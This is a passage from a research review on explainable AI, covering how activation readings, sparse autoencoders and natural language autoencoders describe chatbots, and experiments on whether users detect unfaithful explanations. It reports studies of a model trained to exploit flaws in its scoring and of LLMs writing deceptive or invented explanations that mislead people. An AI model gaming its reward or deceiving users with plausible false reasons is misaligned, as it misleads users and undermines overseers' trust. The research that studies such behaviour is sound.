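Nearly half the participants used the controls to find answers they considered biased. When one of them set socioeconomic status to low, the model shortened the ten-day Maldives itinerary he had asked for to eight days. Three participants got longer or more detailed answers with gender set to male, and a woman who got better answers that way said it "made me sad". A chatbot's answer can also change by chance when the same question is repeated, so a single comparison is weak evidence of bias, but it gives the user something specific to test.

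Participants wanted to see the estimates (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to have the controls (6.0), but five described seeing the estimates as uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it had described them correctly, which is a poor guide to the quality of its travel advice. The study did not measure whether the panel helped anyone get better advice or reject bad advice.

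### Readings of a chatbot's personality

A display can also describe the chatbot instead of the user. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) instructed a model to be empathetic and then unempathetic, averaged its activations in each case, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the activations, much like a probe's weights. The reading measures how far the current activations lie along that direction. They did the same for seven other traits, including toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with users).

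Eighty people then wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot, and about half saw a chart of its predicted traits before they talked to it. This group rated the chart 6.0 out of 7 for helpfulness, but they revised their instructions no more often than the others, ended up with similar chatbots, and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They reported more trust in the chatbot afterwards (5.6 compared with 5.1), but the change in trust from before the chat did not differ significantly between the groups.

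More trust was not clearly justified, because some of the readings were poor. The researchers had tested the readings on instructions written to express each trait at five levels. The level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the readings for traits such as empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for the tendency to make things up. The chart showed the poor readings alongside the better ones.

A larger experiment seems more encouraging. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) had 246 people talk to a chatbot for ten minutes and rate it on six traits. Some saw no readings, some a fixed chart based on the chatbot's instructions, and some a live chart that changed with every message. Seeing either chart brought people's ratings closer to the average readings by about a third of a standard deviation, and the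 live chart brought them closer than the fixed one by a similar amount.

But the researchers treated the readings as the right answers, so people who relied on the chart were bound to score well. One participant asked for advice on making friends, ignored the live chart and gave the chatbot the highest rating for empathy. The researchers counted this as a large error because the empathy reading had been negative throughout. The replies did read as supportive, though, so the error may have been in the reading.

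Karny and colleagues argue that participants could not simply copy the chart, because they had to judge the whole conversation. Their argument may show that people paid attention to the readings, but not that the readings matched the chatbot's behaviour. In an earlier session without charts, people's ratings were further from the readings after the conversation than before it. Either people misjudge chatbots they have just talked to, or the readings measure something other than what people see in the replies. Independent ratings of the replies could help settle which is true.

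### Labelled features

A probe can detect only what its designer thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large collection of recurring patterns, and describes a model's activations at any moment as a combination of a few of them:

activations ≈ strength₁ × pattern₁ + strength₂ × pattern₂ + …

Researchers call these patterns features, although they are not inputs like income or age. The patterns come without names, so a person or another language model reads the texts in which a pattern is strongest and writes a label. A display could then list the labels of the strongest patterns in each part of a conversation, such as "consumer law" and "refusal letters".

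The label given to a pattern may be wrong. If the texts in which the pattern is strongest are all rejection letters from banks, someone might label it "refused loans", even though it also appears in rejection letters from universities. A user who saw that label while discussing a university application would be misled, even if the SAE had correctly detected the pattern. Even when the label is accurate, the model may not use the pattern it describes, a limitation that accurate probes share.

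An SAE can also lack a feature for an idea. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had AI agents investigate a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in how its answers were scored. One of the model's habits was adding chocolate to recipes. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected this habit to the others, and it did not reliably help the agents find the cause.

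### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success in that investigation with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in sentences. It consists of two language models. The first turns the activations into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Training rewards both for a close match, measured as

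match = 1 − rebuilding error / error from always guessing the average activations

The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. The texts can be informative. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the texts referred to Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

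They also tested whether the texts described something the model used. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a rabbit, and the text for the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the text's references from rabbits to mice, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. The model then switched to rhymes such as "mouse" or "house" in only about half the attempts.

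The training does not require the sentences to be true. For a passage about Korean history, one text named a historical source that the passage did not mention. The name may have helped to rebuild the activations because it fits the topic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a close match shows only that a text contains enough information to identify the activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev. Its descriptions could be used to identify the right activations among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better than the descriptions for classifying the same activations.

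Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims stayed about equally common during training, even though the match improved. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were also more reliable. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. Using these rewards and penalties throughout training made the sentences vague.

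Both studies checked statements against the text the model had read, which a user can do herself because she can see the conversation. She is more likely to want to know why the model answered as it did, and that is much harder to check. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the sentences could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance improved early in training and then levelled off, and none of their changes to the method raised it.

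*Would this change your answer?* also tested readings of activations. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". AI agents had to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Access to NLAs, labelled SAE features or a third tool that answers questions about activations did not improve their predictions. The NLA texts usually mentioned both the edited content and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

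There seems to be no published study in which ordinary users saw labelled SAE features or NLA sentences, so it is unknown whether either would help users or how often either would mislead them. NLA sentences could mislead users because they read like a report of what the model was thinking. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise researchers to read the sentences for themes and to confirm what they suggest by other methods, but someone using a chat assistant would usually have no other method.

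## Do users notice when a display is unfaithful?

Suppose the loan applicant gets a letter that reads, "Your account balance is too low." The words are the same whether the bank's model used her balance or only her income, so she can't tell whether the letter is faithful by reading it more carefully.

A user can notice other things about an explanation, such as a reason that sounds silly or conflicts with something she knows. Researchers test how far this protects people by keeping a system's output the same and changing only the explanation.

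### A biased model with an acceptable explanation

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether the defendant would flee or reoffend if released on bail. The students most wanted it to use previous time in jail and failures to appear in court, and were most opposed to it using race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted it to use.

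The model was a list of if-then rules, so people could read it in full. The researchers wrote three explanations of it, which were other rule lists that agreed with its predictions at least 97% of the time. They showed each of 41 students one of the four lists and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Rules the student saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
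| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four facts | 70% |
| Explanation with the two wanted facts but not race or gender | 88% |

The students all judged the same model. Only about ten students saw each list, so the difference between 70% and 88% could be chance, but the effect of leaving out race and gender is too large for that. Their written reasons mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared, which was a sensible test. They wrongly assumed that the list named the facts the model used, although the researchers had warned them that the explanations were not causal.

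The false lists could match the model's predictions for the same reason that a letter blaming a low balance can predict a model that uses only income. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the match can even be perfect. Suppose every customer of a bank has either a high income and a high balance or a low income and a low balance, and the model looks only at income:

| Applicant | Income | Balance | Model's decision | Decision by the letter's rule (balance) |
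|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | High | High | Approve | Approve |
| Real | Low | Low | Refuse | Refuse |
| Invented | Low | High | Refuse | Approve |

The letter's rule is right about every real customer, and only the invented one exposes it.

### Explanations without content

In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copy machine. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why the researcher should go first.

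*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports a test for the same effect with a nutrition app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. A second saw empty ones, in which the app requested her age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". A third read how the app would calculate her calorie needs from these details, and how certain each recommendation was.

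| Out of 10 people | No explanation | Empty | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that the explanations made the algorithm more understandable | | 8 | 9 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

These groups are tiny, and everyone in them had a background in IT. The empty explanations also contained a promise, that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them. The app was also a mock-up with no algorithm, so even the informative explanations were not true of a working system. Still, Eiband and colleagues rightly point out that an experiment that compares an explanation only with no explanation can't show that people responded to its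 content.

Invented reasons can also be detailed. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) had 80 people guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them the predictions of a simulated AI that was right half the time. Half the participants also read reasons that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. The AI supposedly knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics, yet some of the reasons included praise for the singer's delivery or the tempo.

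None of the participants pointed out that the reasons were invented, although only 23 answered the questions about the explanations. One of them thought the AI had used the melody, and another named the instruments. But the reasons did not make people follow the AI more. Seven of the 40 people who saw them switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw none.

### Highlights that look wrong

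People sometimes react to a bad explanation. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) recruited 327 people to label 15 tweets as offensive or not, then label them again with a classifier's answers on the screen. The screen highlighted the four words that mattered most to the classifier for some participants, four random words for others, and nothing for the rest. The researchers used three classifiers, including one trained on reversed labels so that it was nearly always wrong.

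| Average reported trust | True highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right 97% of the time | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Right 76% of the time | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Right 3% of the time | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

People trusted random highlights less than true ones only with the middling classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that its regular mistakes made people pay more attention. People knew what an offensive word looks like, so they could judge a highlight on a harmless word implausible. They might not have objected if a designer had highlighted the rudest words, whatever the classifier had used, but Papenmeier and colleagues leave this question open.

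The faithful highlights also led more participants to abandon correct answers. When the most accurate classifier was wrong and a participant had been right, 36% of those who saw faithful highlights switched to its wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw random highlights and 6% of those who saw none. Each person had about one chance to make this mistake, so the exact figures are uncertain.

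Users who judge a display by its plausibility can also be misled by a faithful one. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System Accuracy in Intelligent Systems*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made less sense to humans. If an accurate model relies on patterns that people find strange, a faithful display could make it seem less accurate than it is.

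People may not react to an unfaithful display if they have no strong idea of what a good reason looks like. In *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues asked 30 people to predict school students' grades with the help of LIME or SHAP charts. They adjusted some charts to match the features that mattered to the model and altered others so that they did not match. Reported trust was about the same with either kind of chart or none. On the study's measure of behaviour, people did better with either kind of chart than with none, and the two kinds did not differ significantly.

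Wang and colleagues call this measure "behaviour-based trust", but it is the share of appropriate decisions, which is closer to accuracy. Oddly, false charts improved decisions as much as true ones. Participants seem to have also had the true ranking of features, which could have made up for a false chart, and a study of 30 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

### False claims about the world

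Users can more easily catch an explanation that is false about something they can see. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which people identified birds with an AI's help. Deliberately incorrect explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts. Experts can check an explanation against the photograph but, like novices, they can't check it against the network. In a similar study by Spitzer and colleagues, on architectural styles, people who had read incorrect explanations also did worse afterwards without the AI.

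Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested whether false arguments change people's beliefs. In a preregistered experiment, 589 people each rated 20 trivia statements or news headlines from "definitely false" to "definitely true", read an AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an argument for it. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw an argument moved further towards it than those who saw only the verdict.

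The deceptive arguments also changed beliefs more than the honest ones did. This comparison is harder to interpret, because the verdicts differed along with the arguments. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up by only one point but down by three, so the deceptive arguments may have had a larger effect because ratings could move further in their direction. People found arguments less credible when the conclusion didn't follow from the reasons given. Readers can find this kind of flaw by reading the text, as they can the contradictions that researchers planted in reasoning steps, but a false argument with sound logic has no such flaw to find.

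### Comparing two explanations

People may judge an invented explanation more harshly when they can compare it with other responses. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with an assistant's help. GPT-3.5 wrote the headlines, sometimes with its reasons and sometimes with reasons the researchers had told it to make up. When people rated each response separately, trust was high and did not differ significantly between styles (p = 0.60). When they ranked responses side by side, they placed those with invented reasons clearly below all the others except one that claimed to have thought deeply but gave no reasons, which they ranked lowest.

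This is weaker evidence that people notice unfaithful explanations than it first appears. The model wrote a new headline for each style, so people may partly have ranked the headlines. The "genuine" reasons were the model's own account, which may also have been false. The model was told to invent a completely fake explanation but wasn't asked to make it believable, so people may have preferred whichever reasons sounded more sensible. They might have ranked a more convincing fake first.

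Comparing explanations of different cases can also help. In Spillner and colleagues' study, one participant noticed that the reasons for different songs contradicted one another, although each seemed plausible alone. Wang and colleagues showed people a chart for one student, then charts for two slightly altered versions of that student. People made more appropriate decisions when the scores stayed steady than when they varied widely, but reported the same trust in both. A steady chart isn't necessarily faithful, since a chart that showed the same scores for every student would also be steady. Two charts can also disagree without either being false, because correct methods can give different scores.

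### Predicting the next output

If the applicant believes the letter, she can use it to predict what the model will do with someone else, then check whether she was right. Baer and colleagues tested how well this works when the display is wrong by a known amount. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each line's class depended on one bump or dip hidden among random ones, and a heatmap highlighted where to look. For some groups, the researchers shifted the highlight so that only part of it covered the right place, but the heatmaps looked alike in every group.

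People practised on 20 lines, seeing the AI's answer after each prediction, and then made predictions for 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Share of the highlight in the right place | 100% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were right | 69% | 63% | 54% | 53% |
| People who could name the rule | 14 of 51 | 17 of 51 | 4 of 50 | 2 of 48 |

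People were clearly less accurate when the highlights were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct, but the result for 85% was inconclusive. Of the people shown fully correct highlights, 59% said they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, 40% and 37% still said so, although many of them had just practised with feedback and done little better than guessing.

Unfaithful displays are hard to notice partly because a user who wrongly predicts the AI's output may have been shown a false display or may have misread a true one. Even with fully correct highlights, 28 of the 51 participants got fewer than 16 of the 20 predictions right, so failing to predict the AI wasn't a reliable sign of a bad display.

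An explanation that correctly predicts a model's decisions can also mislead users. The explanation that users trusted most in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study agreed with the biased model 98.2% of the time. A law student who used it to predict the model's decisions about ordinary defendants would nearly always have been right, and might have come to trust it even more.

### Changing an input

Changing one input is a stronger check because it separates facts that normally go together, as with the invented customer who has a low income and a high balance. Someone using a chat assistant can do this by asking again with one detail changed, but a refused applicant usually can't rerun the bank's model.

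Lakkaraju and Bastani tried something close to this with six other law students, who could ask for different explanations of the same biased model. For example, a student could ask how it treated defendants of different races and get rules sorted by race. Only one of the six trusted the model, compared with 88% of those who read the most misleading list, though six people is a very small sample. The check worked because the tool's explanations were accurate and these students knew to ask about race. A company that wanted to hide the bias would be unlikely to offer such a tool.

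None of these studies let people change the inputs while giving some a faithful display and others a false one, so they can't show how often users would catch a false display by changing inputs. Users may also misread how the output changes. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always improve human-AI team's classification accuracy* (2024) let people steer which parts of a bird photograph a classifier used. In one case, the classifier correctly named a Rufous Hummingbird but switched to Anna Hummingbird after a user intervened. The switch made users more likely to reject the original, correct answer.

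## Which displays help people make better decisions?

People who have to accept or reject a model's output may not care how the model produced it, as long as the display helps them decide correctly. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) notes that comparisons of explanation styles have given contradictory results. In one study it cites, seeing similar examples helped people predict incomes better than they did without AI, at least when the AI was right. Seeing feature scores tended to increase overreliance when the AI was wrong.

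### When the AI is about as good as the user

In many early studies, the AI was far more accurate than the participants, so explanations could improve their decisions just by making them copy it more often. The flat-pricing experiments had this problem too. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered LSAT questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Participants judging reviews could earn a bonus for scoring over 90%, which they couldn't reach by copying the AI.

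Everyone who had help from an AI saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw highlights or written reasons, either for the AI's answer alone or for its top two answers. Each group had about 100 people.

People judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. When an explanation of the AI's answer was added, accuracy was 88%. Explanations written by a person didn't significantly improve accuracy either. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the net change was small. For book reviews, explanations helped people even when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot.

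Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's second-choice answer only when the AI was unsure. This made people follow the AI less in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve, perhaps because they had no better answer of their own.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in *AI Transparency Paradox*, a study of 257 medical students in China who made 3,855 diagnoses. For each case, a student divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o, and divided the points again. About half the students also read reasons for the advice, such as the patient's abdominal pain and raised white blood cell count. The advice was right 73.4% of the time.

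| Average points given to the right diagnosis | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 87.4 | 14.3 |
| Advice with reasons | 93.7 | 9.4 |
| Difference | +6.3 | −4.9 |

The paper's abstract gives different effects, a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. Those figures would give an overall gain of 1.9 points, while the table's figures give 3.3 (0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9), much closer to the reported gain of about 3.2. With either set of figures, the reasons helped on average only because the advice was usually right. If the effects in the table stayed the same, reasons would do more harm than good once the advice was right less than 44% of the time.

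Most of the harm from wrong advice occurred even when students saw no reasons for it. Students who started with the right diagnosis gave it 79.9 points before the advice. After wrong advice, they gave it 35.7 points if they saw no reasons and 21.3 if they did.

Khanna and colleagues propose showing reasons only when the AI is confident enough, and estimate that this would be worth 25% to 40% more than always showing them. But they did not test it on people, and a somewhat similar design that Bansal and colleagues tested did not improve accuracy.

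### Pooling hundreds of results

A meta-analysis combines many experiments by putting their results on a common scale. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores within a group typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.5 means the averages differ by 5 points. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI.

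| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect of including an explanation | Not significant | Larger gains over people alone |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The 2026 figure for the second comparison comes from only 171 results.

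The newer finding on explanations, which looks encouraging, concerns only how much better people do with AI than alone. When the AI is better than people at the task, an explanation can increase this gain just by making them accept more of the AI's answers. The analysis also tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may have differed from those without in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues describe these results as exploratory.

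In the 2024 analysis, the relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more than explanations did. The combination beat both the person and the AI when people were better than the AI on their own (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one of the pooled studies, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%. They identified 81% of birds alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

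They also suggest that researchers might pay less attention to explanations, but they only analyzed whether an explanation was present. Averaging over every kind of explanation could hide a few that help a lot.

### Can the user check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify that the answer is right. If an AI names Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives it, the person can verify the answer by reading that sentence. But if an AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the person still can't tell whether the answer is right, because the review may go on to call the film disappointing.

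They sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not beat both. In the remaining three they did, but they did as well with the AI when they were not shown the explanation.

That is a striking match, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations could be checked, presumably knowing how the studies had turned out. One of the five successes, a study of quiz questions by Shi Feng and Jordan Boyd-Graber, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, a team that included Fok and Weld, had earlier listed what appears to be the same study among those where the AI did better alone.

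The account does fit the medical students' results. A student can confirm that the patient has the symptoms named in the advice, but several diseases may share those symptoms, so reasons that are true of the patient can still support the wrong diagnosis.

### Is checking worth the effort?

People don't always check a system's output when they can. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, most participants never opened any of the sources they were offered. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

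They tested this with mazes, and an invented example shows the reasoning. A maze has four possible exits, only one of which can be reached, and an AI that is right 80% of the time picks one. A participant values her effort at 12 cents a minute. She could:

- accept the AI's answer, at no cost
- trace the AI's route, highlighted on the maze, which takes ten seconds and costs 2 cents
- follow the same route in written directions ("left, up, right..."), which takes a minute and costs 12 cents
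- solve the maze alone, which takes two minutes and costs 24 cents

If she checks the route and finds that it goes through a wall, she then has to solve the maze herself. This happens one time in five, so it adds an average of 4.8 cents to the cost of either kind of check. Her average earnings minus the cost of her effort, in cents, depend on the bonus for a right answer:

| | Bonus of 1 cent | Bonus of 50 cents | Bonus of $2 |
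|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | 0.8 | 40 | 160 |
| Trace the highlighted route | −5.8 | 43.2 | 193.2 |
| Follow the written directions | −15.8 | 33.2 | 183.2 |
| Solve the maze alone | −23 | 26 | 176 |

When a user solves a maze with an AI's help for a 50-cent bonus, checking the AI's suggestion is worthwhile if the route is highlighted, but not if written directions give the same information. With a 1-cent bonus, the user should accept whatever the AI suggests. With a $2 bonus, even solving the maze alone is better than accepting the suggestion without checking it.

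Five experiments with 731 people mostly bear this out. Highlighted routes reduced overreliance in large mazes, which were hard to solve by hand, but not in small ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected them to help in medium-sized mazes too, but found no clear effect. Written directions didn't help in mazes of any size. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for a right answer instead of 1 cent. In one version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, but none of them accepted a wrong answer.

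Wrong answers were unusually easy to spot in the mazes, because each came with a route that visibly broke the rules. Few real explanations make errors this obvious. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few techniques that make checking an answer much less work than doing the task.

A loan decision is an example where an explanation doesn't make the system's output easier to check. Suppose a loan officer sees that the applicant's balance counted −24 points, her income −5 and her age −3. The officer can compare the underlying figures with the application in seconds but still won't know whether the applicant would repay. More time wouldn't help, because repayment depends partly on things that haven't happened yet.

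This also makes good reliance hard to define. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications that get the same advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual measures, accepting the advice was right in one case and overreliance in the other. Fok and Weld would prefer to ask whether people rely on whichever is more likely to be right, themselves or the system, given what they know at the time.

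### Explanations that are convincingly wrong

Some explanations are quick to read but slow to check. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people in five groups judged whether difficult claims were true. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, and a third saw ten passages from Wikipedia.

| | Claim only | ChatGPT's explanation | Wikipedia passages |
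|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all claims | 59% | 74% | 73% |
| When ChatGPT was right | 61% | 87% | 79% |
| When ChatGPT was wrong | 49% | 35% | 54% |
| Minutes per claim | | 1.0 | 2.5 |

With the explanation, people spent a minute and a half less on each claim, but this seems to be largely because they relied on it instead of checking the claim themselves. They spent about as long on claims where ChatGPT was wrong as on those where it was right, and many said they found its explanation convincing or knew nothing about the topic. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so they would have done slightly better by always copying its answer.

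If people kept judging claims as accurately as they did in this study, explanations would lead to more correct judgements than passages whenever ChatGPT was right more than about 70% of the time. Passages would still be better for anyone who mainly needs to avoid being misled. Showing the passages and the explanation together worked no better than showing the passages alone.

### Making people think first

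Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that the problem is habit, because people seldom study each explanation and instead act on a general view of how competent the AI is. A better explanation won't help someone who isn't reading it, so they tried to make people think before accepting the AI's advice.

Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide on their own first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The results for picking out the ingredient were:

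| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | | 64% | 48% |

Making people think first more than tripled their success on the meals the AI got wrong, but they still did far worse on those meals than people with no AI. It made no real difference to accuracy over all the meals. The figures imply that people did slightly worse when the AI was right, which cancelled out most of the benefit.

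Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Of the ratings that compared the two kinds of AI help, only perceived complexity differed significantly (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Average trust and liking were lower for the designs that made people think, but those differences could be due to chance. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more from being made to think, at least when they were scored on getting both the ingredient and its replacement right.

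The experiment with medical students suggests that thinking first isn't enough. All of them committed to a diagnosis before they saw any advice, and reasons still drew them further towards wrong answers. They might have done even worse if the advice had come first, but the experiment didn't test this. In the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, people who had already made a decision also let the AI's reasoning override what they knew.

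### Evidence for every option

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that systems show evidence for and against each option the person is considering, instead of recommending one. A doctor who suspected pneumonia could see which test results supported this and which counted against it, then do the same for influenza. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for decisions made in very large numbers.

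Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on house prices, which participants had to classify as low, medium or high. They measured how strongly each fact about a house supported an option:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the fact if the option is true / probability of the fact if it is false)

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are well built, compared with 15% of other houses. Good construction then gets a weight of log(0.60/0.15) = 1.39 in favour of a high price. A fact that is less common among high-priced houses than among others gets a negative weight.

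One group saw the AI's recommendation with the evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same evidence without the recommendation, and a third saw the evidence for all three price ranges, also without a recommendation. The third group made the most accurate decisions. It relied on wrong predictions less than the first group did, but ignored slightly more correct ones. It ignored fewer correct predictions than the second group, so hiding the recommendation doesn't explain the whole benefit.

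However, participants could work out the hidden recommendation by adding up the evidence for each price range. Each range contained the same number of houses, so the range with the highest total weight was the model's prediction.

Two-sided arguments in words have had less success. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, another group read ChatGPT-generated arguments both that a claim was true and that it was false. This reduced overreliance, but this group judged no more claims correctly than the group that read the Wikipedia passages. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, explaining the top two answers did not significantly improve accuracy either. The arguments for and against in the study by Palod and colleagues showed promising results, but the groups were too small to establish whether the arguments helped.

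The difference may be due to the source of the evidence. Le and colleagues calculated weights the same way for every option, whereas ChatGPT had to argue for a false conclusion every time and sometimes made things up. When asked to refute a true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, it answered that Neptune has 14. Readers can easily catch that mistake, but few could have caught an invented space mission.

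### A checkable argument need not be faithful

The AI in the maze experiments was simulated, and the researchers drew the routes. The routes therefore could not be true of any model's process, yet they helped people reject wrong answers. People can check a route against the walls no matter who or what produced it. They can also check a worked sum, even if a language model wrote it after settling on the answer. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to whether an explanation improves a single decision.

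Even a faithful explanation may give the user nothing to check. The loan officer's points are exactly true of the bank's formula, but they don't help her tell a good borrower from a bad one.

But faithfulness can matter even for a single decision when the user has no way to check the answer. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung. If the highlight is faithful, the doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis, though it might still be right. If another method had produced a more sensible-looking highlight, the doctor would have missed the warning. Fok and Weld also accept that faithful explanations can help people learn, over many decisions, what an AI is good at, and can help developers find faults.

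The refused applicant wants to know which of her data led to the refusal, rather than to decide whether to accept the bank's output. If the model used only her income, an argument about low balances would mislead her, even if it were sound and she could verify its statistics.
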